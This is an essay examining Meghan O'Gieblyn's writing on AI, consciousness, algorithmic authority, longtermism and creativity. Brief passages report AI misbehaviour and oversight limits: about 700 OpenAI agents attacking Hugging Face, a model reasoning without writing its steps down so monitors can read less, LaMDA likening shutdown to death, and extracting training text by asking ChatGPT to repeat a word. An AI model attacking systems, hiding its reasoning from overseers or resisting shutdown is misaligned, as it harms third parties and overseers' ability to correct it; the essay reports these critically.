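O'Gieblyn borrows an argument from the philosopher John Searle to explain why imitating a mind might not be enough to produce one. Nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to get them wet, so why expect a simulation of consciousness to be conscious? She compares the hope that a simulation will be conscious to imitative magic, in which people let water run through their fingers to bring rain. The argument works only if consciousness is like rain. A simulated calculator really does add, because adding is just following the right steps. People who hold the computer theory think that consciousness is more like adding, and the rainstorm example does not show that they are wrong.

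In "We Did Our Best!", her 2026 essay for The New York Review of Books, O'Gieblyn discusses researchers who compare their machines to children. Her example is Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who led the creation of ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs for training machines to recognise objects. In a 2015 TED talk, Li showed a photograph of her son and said that no one tells a child how to see, and that children learn from experience. This was excellent engineering advice, similar to Turing's 1950 proposal to build a child's mind and educate it. But the comparison makes the machine seem more like a child than it was. Li's team paid tens of thousands of online workers to label the photographs, so people told the machine what it was looking at far more often than anyone tells a child. O'Gieblyn calls the confusion between "product and progeny" a delusion, but she had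 been drawn to it herself. In the Paris Review extract she remembers reading recipes that early neural networks had invented, such as "artichoke gelatin dogs", and thinking, "They are trying so hard!"

### What reviewers made of the book

O'Gieblyn told The Millions that she kept trying to leave herself out of the book and could not get the balance right. Then she realized that she was struggling with the book's own subject, since we can observe consciousness only from the inside. The problem went away once she included more of her own story.

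Most reviewers liked the book. Art Edwards, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, called her personal account only the seed of the book and admired how well she distilled other thinkers' arguments. Simon thought her most lasting contribution might be her account of how new technology changes people's idea of consciousness. Kirkus Reviews called her a "whip-smart stylist" but found the book "sometimes overly digressive". The complaint is partly fair, because the book moves from a robot dog to quantum mechanics and back, and readers may lose track of what the dog was meant to show.

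Walter Cummins, another admirer, asked an AI program to imitate her. The paragraph it produced, about webs of algorithms and the paradox of connection, had no detail as specific as the shelf of Marxist criticism that, according to her husband, had especially interested Aibo. Cummins also mistakenly describes Geneva, the chatbot O'Gieblyn talks to at the end of the book, as a ChatGPT bot. ChatGPT came out more than a year after the book.

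### Writing without thinking

O'Gieblyn's essay "Babel" is about GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released to a limited group of users in 2020. Language Hat's blog post *Babel* reprints long passages from it. A machine that writes was a more personal subject for O'Gieblyn than a robot dog, because she was stuck on a book she was trying to write at the time.

GPT-3 scores every possible next word (strictly, every word fragment) and then picks one at random, favoring those with higher scores. A setting called temperature (*T*) controls how much the scores matter. The probability of a word with score *z* is proportional to e^(*z*/*T*). Suppose that after "My favorite animal is" the only candidates are "a dog", with a score of 4, "a dragon", with 2, and "a Wibblezoo", an animal that GPT-3 made up, with 0. At a temperature of 1, "a dog" has an 87% chance and "a Wibblezoo" less than 2%. At a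 temperature of 2, "a dog" falls to 67% and "a Wibblezoo" rises to 9%. At temperatures near zero, the model picks "a dog" almost every time, and because words that have just appeared tend to score well, it can get stuck repeating itself. Raising the temperature makes the writing stranger without adding any knowledge. O'Gieblyn enjoyed the results, including a title for a PBS documentary, *It's Not Easy With Floofs on the Moon*.

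GPT-3 also made mistakes that no person would. It could fail to guess that a toaster is heavier than a pencil, and it asserted that a foot has two eyes. O'Gieblyn attributed these "world-modeling errors" to its lack of sensory access to the world, and compared such models to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who know things only by their shadows. Current models answer such questions easily. Much of the improvement came from larger models and further training on text, which suggests that text contains more information about physical objects than her explanation allowed. Many models now learn from images and sound as well. They still make mistakes, but mistakes of this kind can no longer support an argument that machines do not understand the world.

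O'Gieblyn reported that GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, copied about 1% of its output word for word from its training text, including pages of Harry Potter and the first 800 digits of pi. Her examples match those that Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published in December 2020, though they gave a more cautious figure of at least 0.1%. She calls the term "eidetic memorization" an industry euphemism for plagiarism, but Carlini and colleagues defined it exactly. A model has memorised a piece of text *k*-eidetically if someone can extract the text from the model and it appears in at most *k* of the training documents. Memorisation is more worrying when *k* is small. Reciting the Bible, which appears in many training documents, is less worrying than reciting somebody's phone number, which may have appeared only once. Memorisation persisted in later models. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues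 got ChatGPT to reproduce training text by asking it to repeat a single word forever.

O'Gieblyn wondered what it would be like to produce language without consciousness, as GPT-3 did, so she went to a hypnotist and tried automatic writing. When she read the pages closely, she found that she had copied too. One line inverted an image from Ezra Pound, and a phrase came from *Lolita*. Psychologists call this cryptomnesia, mistaking a memory for a new idea. She also remembered the women at her childhood church who spoke in tongues and insisted that the words were not their own. She says brain scans have confirmed this, but that overstates the evidence. In the best-known study, from 2006, Andrew Newberg and colleagues scanned five women and found reduced activity in the frontal lobes. This fits a loss of deliberate control, but the women's own brains still produced the words.

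Her experiment suggests that a person can write fluently with very little conscious control, but not that she writes the way GPT-3 does. David Eddyshaw, a commenter on Language Hat, observed that a process can be automatic, in that it needs no conscious input, without being machine-like. He said his own subconscious was better at cryptic crosswords than he was.

O'Gieblyn's conclusion is more about reading than writing. She had been poring over her hypnosis texts as if they were scripture, unable to tell which images mattered, until a friend texted her, "I think you get to decide what's meaningful?" She realised that she had been refusing to interpret the images, and that they had no fixed meaning without a conscious interpreter. This seems right about text that nobody meant anything by, but less convincing about ordinary writing, since a shopping list means what its author meant even if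 nobody reads it. It is also hard to apply to machines without already assuming whether they can interpret. A current model can comment on its own draft and revise it. If that counts as interpretation, machines can interpret, but if interpretation has to be conscious, we first need to know whether machines are conscious.

### How much of life is automatic?

If people can write on autopilot, they may do many other things that way too. O'Gieblyn discusses this in "Routine Maintenance", her January 2022 essay for *Harper's*, reprinted in the Collegium Institute and SNF Paideia Program's *Wellness and the Good Life Reader* (2022). She notices that economists use the word "routine" differently from everyone else. In an influential 2003 paper, David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane counted a task as routine if a programmer could reduce it to clear rules. In ordinary speech, a routine task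 is one that people do often. The violinist Adolf Busch must have played Beethoven's concerto very often, but when a colleague asked how he managed one passage, he began to demonstrate and found he could no longer play it.

Defenders of automated decisions say that human decisions are just as unthinking. O'Gieblyn replies that even our deepest habits come with sensations that make us stop when something goes wrong, as when people catch themselves driving home to an old address. She draws on the nineteenth-century French philosopher Félix Ravaisson's idea that a habit can shift between mechanism and free reflection. An algorithm trained on past loan decisions, by contrast, tends to repeat any bias in them.

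But a system can correct an error without feeling it. Thermostats do, and recent language models often catch a mistake partway through an answer. O'Gieblyn has shown that habits are flexible, but not that feeling makes them so, and whether feeling has any effect is close to the question she began with. The essay also includes a funny example of her attachment to routine. When her husband persuades her to abandon her routine for a walk in the arboretum, she enjoys it so much that she suggests they do it every day.

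### Could anyone recognise a conscious machine?

Some people in AI think there is little difference between human minds and machines. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted, "I am a stochastic parrot, and so r u." The linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors had coined "stochastic parrot" for a system that strings words together by probability without reference to meaning. The serious version of Altman's joke is that human thought is itself a kind of prediction. In a 2022 study, Ariel Goldstein and colleagues analyzed brain recordings from nine people listening to a podcast and found signs that the listeners were predicting each word before they heard it.

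O'Gieblyn told Nautilus that she thinks the human mind is fundamentally different from AI. Language models draw on statistical probabilities, whereas people typically use language to create meaning with one another. Goldstein's result is compatible with this, because a listener who predicts words may also want to know what the speaker means, and a speaker usually wants to communicate something. But "predicting the next word" describes the task engineers train a model to do, not what the model has to represent to do it well.

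Consciousness is a separate question, since a machine might use language differently from us and still feel something. When the interviewer asked how we would know if a model were conscious, O'Gieblyn answered, "I have no idea." Her intuition was that it would have to say something convincing about its experience, showing emotion and self-awareness, but she pointed out that models had already done that. LaMDA, a Google chatbot, told the engineer Blake Lemoine that being turned off would be "exactly like death", and Lemoine became convinced that it was sentient. A Google spokeswoman, quoted on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, replied that LaMDA tends to go along with leading questions. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas describes asking LaMDA whether it was a philosophical zombie, a being that behaves exactly like a person but has no inner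 life. LaMDA answered that it was conscious, but a zombie would give the same answer.

O'Gieblyn told Nautilus that the consensus was "definitely" that AI has no first-person experience, though she asked how anyone could prove it. That consensus has since weakened. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) write that scientists increasingly take seriously the idea that AI systems might soon be sentient. *Michael Pollan Says AI Isn't Conscious* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026) reports that neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton was fairly confident that AI already showed signs of sentience, and that Anthropic head Dario Amodei has said he cannot be sure that his company's chatbot is not conscious.

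Others have proposed better tests than conversation. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner suggested keeping a machine from learning what people say about consciousness, then seeing whether it arrives at the idea by itself. Ordinary language models cannot take this test because they have read so much about consciousness. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues instead listed features that a conscious machine should have according to leading scientific theories. They assumed, as a working hypothesis, that running the right computations is enough for consciousness. This is the metaphor O'Gieblyn distrusts, taken literally, so someone who shares her doubts could agree that a machine had every feature on the list and still not know whether it felt anything.

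## Why does she distrust talk of AI as a saviour, a destroyer or a god?

People can defer to a machine without believing that it is conscious. In *Good Shepherds*, an essay for *The Believer*, O'Gieblyn gives the example of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that in 2016 beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading players of the board game Go. Midway through the match, AlphaGo made a move so odd that everyone in the room thought it was a mistake. The move proved decisive, and even the program's creator could not explain it. Computers had long been faster than people, but O'Gieblyn thought that they had now surpassed people's understanding as well. She noted that the CIA was already using similar programs to anticipate social unrest.

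### Judgements without reasons

O'Gieblyn's professors had defended predestination by pointing to the limits of human understanding, much as God answers Job. She said in *The Fraught Promise of Salvation Through Technology*, a broadcast of WNYC's On the Media, that she heard the same answer when people questioned the use of unexplained algorithms in criminal justice, medicine and finance. Defenders replied that the algorithms had far more data than we do and could understand the world in ways we cannot. Several critics had brought up Job before she did.

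Job's God claims to know more than Job. Calvin went further and held that whatever God wills is righteous because God wills it. Nobody says that about an algorithm, so its defenders have to rely on the claim to superior knowledge, which we can often check. If a program predicts which patients have cancer, biopsies will show how often it is right. Trusting a program with a good record isn't blind faith, even if nobody can explain how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane worked out, in 1971, how it relieves pain.

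But people still have to decide what to do with accurate predictions. Suppose a program correctly puts the chance that a defendant will commit another crime at 30%. Whether that is enough to keep him in prison, when he probably wouldn't commit one, depends on how much risk the public should bear for his sake. More data will not answer that question. O'Gieblyn's comparison is most convincing here. In a passage of her book that Walter Cummins quotes, she warns that we are giving up "our duty to create meaning from our empirical observations", including our duty to decide what justice is.

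Sometimes a program is mysterious because a company keeps its method secret, not because the machine is intelligent. Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin man, challenged his prison sentence because the judge had considered a risk score from a program called COMPAS. Its maker kept the method a trade secret, so Loomis could not see the reasons for his score. The state's supreme court rejected his appeal in 2016. Two years later, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which suggests that the secret method may not have been very sophisticated.

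The Book of Job also gives less support to deference than O'Gieblyn's professors did. Job's friends insist that he must have deserved his suffering, since God is just. At the end, God is angry with them and says that Job, who complained, spoke rightly.

Engineers can examine a model in a way that Job could not examine God. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a team at the AI company Anthropic that studies a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, to find out why it did something it should not have done. The team's understanding is far from complete. It used to concentrate on explaining models fully, by breaking them into parts that people could understand, but has shifted much of its effort to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One of the simplest checks, reading the reasoning that a model writes out,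 is also becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. O'Gieblyn is therefore right that the people who build these systems do not fully understand them. But they are working to understand them better, whereas her professors took their inability to understand God as a reason to stop asking.

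### The wish for an oracle

O'Gieblyn thinks some people want a machine they can't argue with. She told Nautilus that the main appeal of AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at most intellectual tasks, is the hope of "some sort of godlike figure" that could settle political conflicts and moral debates. She reasons that a narrow system would be enough to look for cancer treatments or help with climate change, so people who want a general one must want something more. This doesn't follow, because a company might want a general system that it could sell for almost any kind of work, without the expense of building a separate one for each job. O'Gieblyn admitted that she was guessing at motives, and joked that Elon Musk and Sam Altman had read a lot of science fiction as children.

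She gives better reasons why the oracle would disappoint us. Life keeps presenting new situations, and she cites the philosopher Hannah Arendt's idea that we have to think and then think again. She says machines are too rigid for this, and that they mirror our own beliefs because they learn from what people have written. The charge of rigidity no longer fits language models very well, since they can respond to the details of an unfamiliar case and change their answer when someone raises an objection. Her point about mirroring is stronger. People disagree about abortion, so a model that mirrored their beliefs would mirror the disagreement. If it gives one answer anyway, that probably reflects choices its makers made during training, and a user who defers to the model is partly deferring to a company.

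But suppose the machine did know the right answer. We can trust a mechanic without understanding the repair, but someone who gives up meat only because a wiser friend told her to seems to be missing something, because she has no idea what is wrong with eating it. O'Gieblyn would say this person has handed over a task that was her own. Philosophers disagree about how much this matters, and if the friend is right, the animals are better off either way. O'Gieblyn herself gave advice for four years in her *Wired* column "Cloud Support", but readers of an advice column can reject the columnist's reasons.

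### Two ends of the world

On the podcast transcribed by The Nation, O'Gieblyn compared the two loudest camps in the debate about AI to two kinds of Christian. Premillennialists, like her family and her teachers, believe that the world will get worse until Christ returns to begin a thousand-year kingdom. Postmillennialists believe that he will return after a long age of peace and righteousness that believers help bring about. Techno-optimists such as Kurzweil remind her of the postmillennialists, because they expect technology to end suffering and lengthen life. People who fear that AI will wipe out humanity remind her of the premillennialists.

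The comparison describes the mood of each camp better than its view of what people should do. The premillennialists O'Gieblyn grew up with thought that nobody could prevent the destruction of the world, and that they would be taken up to heaven. People who fear extinction from AI expect to die too, and many are trying to prevent it. In that respect they are more like postmillennialists, who think human effort can change history. Some optimists, though, sound like believers in predestination. O'Gieblyn recalled a tweet in which Altman suggested that people who got on board with the future would survive and the rest would be left behind. It reminded her of her family's belief that they were among the elect.

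The same person can also belong to both camps. A Christian has to choose, because Christ cannot return both before and after the same thousand years. But someone can think that AI will probably cure diseases and still give it a 10% chance of killing everyone. Altman promises enormous benefits from AI, and in 2023 he signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from it should be a global priority.

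O'Gieblyn has trouble classifying longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. She has said that when she first heard of it, she thought it was transhumanism under another name, "the same shit basically". Later in the same conversation, she said it resembled premillennialism even more, because neither longtermists nor the Christians she grew up with seemed to care much about climate change.

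Some people, including Bostrom, have written influentially on both transhumanism and longtermism, but the main argument for longtermism does not require anyone to become posthuman. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom supposed that 10^16 people could still live on Earth if humanity avoids extinction. Reducing the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10^-8) would then save an expected 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives, or a hundred million. These are ordinary human lives, though Bostrom gets far larger numbers when he includes digital minds.

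The calculation also shows why O'Gieblyn calls longtermism a way to "escape historical responsibility". If such a tiny change in the odds is worth a hundred million lives, almost nothing we could do for people alive today would matter as much. Nobody can measure a change that small, so a longtermist could justify nearly any project by claiming to have made one. This is a serious objection to the calculation, but many people who worry about AI don't rely on such small probabilities. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at one in ten. If he is right, people alive today have a strong interest in preventing it. He put the chance from climate change at only one in a thousand, so O'Gieblyn is right that some longtermists rank it low. But her church thought the climate did not matter because God was going to destroy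 the world anyway, whereas Ord thinks humanity would probably survive climate change.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

O'Gieblyn also said on the podcast that the hopeful and fearful views of AI "feed off of one another" and sometimes keep people from discussing the harm technology is already doing. Others had made this complaint more strongly. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper about that editorial, also cites a *Washington Post* article in which critics said claims about extinction "sound closer to a religion than research".

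The complaint is a little surprising from O'Gieblyn, who told Publishers Weekly in 2021 that critics of technology paid too much attention to its immediate consequences. But ChatGPT came out between the two interviews, and by 2024 politicians were discussing human extinction. She could reasonably have thought that attention had shifted away from the immediate consequences.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the claim. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. All then rated various risks. In the first experiment, the stories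 about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They also raised ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points.

One result did suggest that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms, if they occurred, 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the effect disappeared in the third and largest experiment. People in that experiment thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

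This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But O'Gieblyn was talking about public conversation, which is harder to test. A person can start worrying about extinction without worrying less about anything else, but a parliament has limited time, and a foundation that pays for one kind of research has less money for another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, makes the same distinction and treats the effects on funding and regulation as an open question.

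Talk of extinction may not be what distracts people from other problems, even if extinction gets more attention than it used to. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT caused a surge of interest and investment in AI, which in turn made more people worry about where AI was heading. The paper concedes that talk of extinction could distract people if it is abstract, concerns only systems that don't exist yet and plays down current harms.

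Many arguments about AI risk now start from what existing systems have done. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face over six days in July 2026. The figure comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices. One of them called the attack a "major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The attack doesn't show that AI will cause extinction, but it is a reason for concern that doesn't come from the Book of Revelation. It was also a present harm, so the objection that talk of AI risk distracts from present harms hardly applies to it.

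O'Gieblyn's more important complaint is that religious stories about technology make it seem inevitable. If there is no God steering history, she said on the podcast, then people are responsible for what they build and can choose not to build it. Competition makes that choice harder, because a company that stops alone may see a rival go ahead, but it doesn't make the technology inevitable. Governments faced a similar problem with the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and in 1987 they agreed to phase them out together.

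She called technological salvation the "crudest, most fundamentalist" version of Christianity, but she does not want to remove religion from the discussion. She preferred a tradition that finds value in human limits, because Christ took human form and shared our suffering. Her example was the Social Gospel, a Protestant movement that worked to improve the lives of the poor. She had earlier cited the same movement as an example of the postmillennial optimism she hears in Kurzweil. The two uses of the example are compatible, since reformers can hope to end poverty without hoping to end death. Together they show that she objects more to what the optimists hope for than to their optimism.

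### A ghost with a payroll

Her July 2026 essay for The Yale Review, "Donna Haraway's Utopian Promise", describes AI as something like a spirit. Haraway's 1985 cyborg was shocking because anyone could see the metal in its flesh. A chatbot has no visible body, and O'Gieblyn writes that it seems to be "everywhere and nowhere", answering from a cloud above our heads. She thinks the wraith is now a better emblem than the cyborg. A wraith can also be a person's ghostly double, and she has in mind the sexual deepfakes people make of women without their consent.

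AI systems depend on the work of many people. O'Gieblyn describes contract workers in poorer countries who label training data for two dollars an hour, and better-paid freelancers in North America who do similar work from home. Haraway had predicted some of this. She expected computers to spread a "homework economy" of insecure jobs done partly at home, in which workers would find it harder to organise. O'Gieblyn adds that AI companies hire through subcontractors, so the workers have little contact with one another. The companies benefit from keeping them out of sight, because the product looks more autonomous and the workers have less power to ask for better pay.

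This labour also weakens the comparison between AI and God, because Calvin's God needs no help from anyone. When a chatbot declines a request or gives one answer rather than another, people have usually influenced that response by writing examples, rating earlier answers or deciding which ratings to use, so users who object to it have someone to complain to.

### Can a machine produce anything new?

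In the essay, O'Gieblyn mainly argues that AI narrows the political imagination. She says machine learning draws on data from the past and recasts old narratives, so by its nature it works against creating new ones. Chatbots steer people towards familiar solutions and offer "the statistical mean of conventional wisdom". She finds it hard not to see this as a "strategic effort to contain and control" what people can imagine.

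This is wrong as a general claim about machine learning, and AlphaGo is a counterexample. It was first trained on human games, but then played against itself and learned from the results. DeepMind's David Silver found that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human making its famous move at about one in ten thousand. It made the move anyway because it calculated that doing so would help it win. In her *Believer* essay, O'Gieblyn quoted a former champion saying, "It's not a human move."

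AI has since produced new mathematics too. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), by Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues, describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes short programs. The researchers tried it on the cap set problem, which resembles the card game Set. Each card has several features, such as colour, with three possible values each, and three cards match if each feature is the same on all three or different on all three. The problem is to find the largest collection with no matching three. For eight features, the largest known collection had 496 cards, and FunSearch found one with 512. Nobody had found such a collection before, so the model could not have copied it from its training data.

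FunSearch succeeded because a second program scored each attempt, and the system gave the best ones back to the model to build on. Engineers train language models in a similar way, by letting them attempt problems and reinforcing whatever works. In mathematics, a program can check whether a proof is valid, so the training can reward a correct proof even if it is unlike anything people have written.

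Politics has no such checker. When workers in the nineteenth century demanded an eight-hour day, they were asking society to value their free time, and no program could have confirmed that they were right. For questions like this, engineers rely partly on people's ratings of a model's answers, which tend to favour what the raters already find reasonable. A new proof doesn't refute O'Gieblyn's point about politics, because mathematicians already agree on what counts as a proof, while accepting a new political idea often means changing one's mind about what counts as a good result.

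There is also some evidence that AI makes people's ideas more alike. In a 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories and let some of them get ideas from GPT-4. Readers thought the stories written with its help were more creative on average, but they also resembled one another more. If millions of people ask the same few models for ideas, their political ideas could also become more alike, even if each person's ideas improve. Companies could cause this without planning to, just by trying to please their customers.

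Haraway also drew on the past, so that alone is not the problem. She took the cyborg from science fiction and from a military culture she opposed, and turned it into a feminist hero. A language model can suggest similar reversals if asked, but most people who use a chatbot at work want help with tasks such as writing an email.
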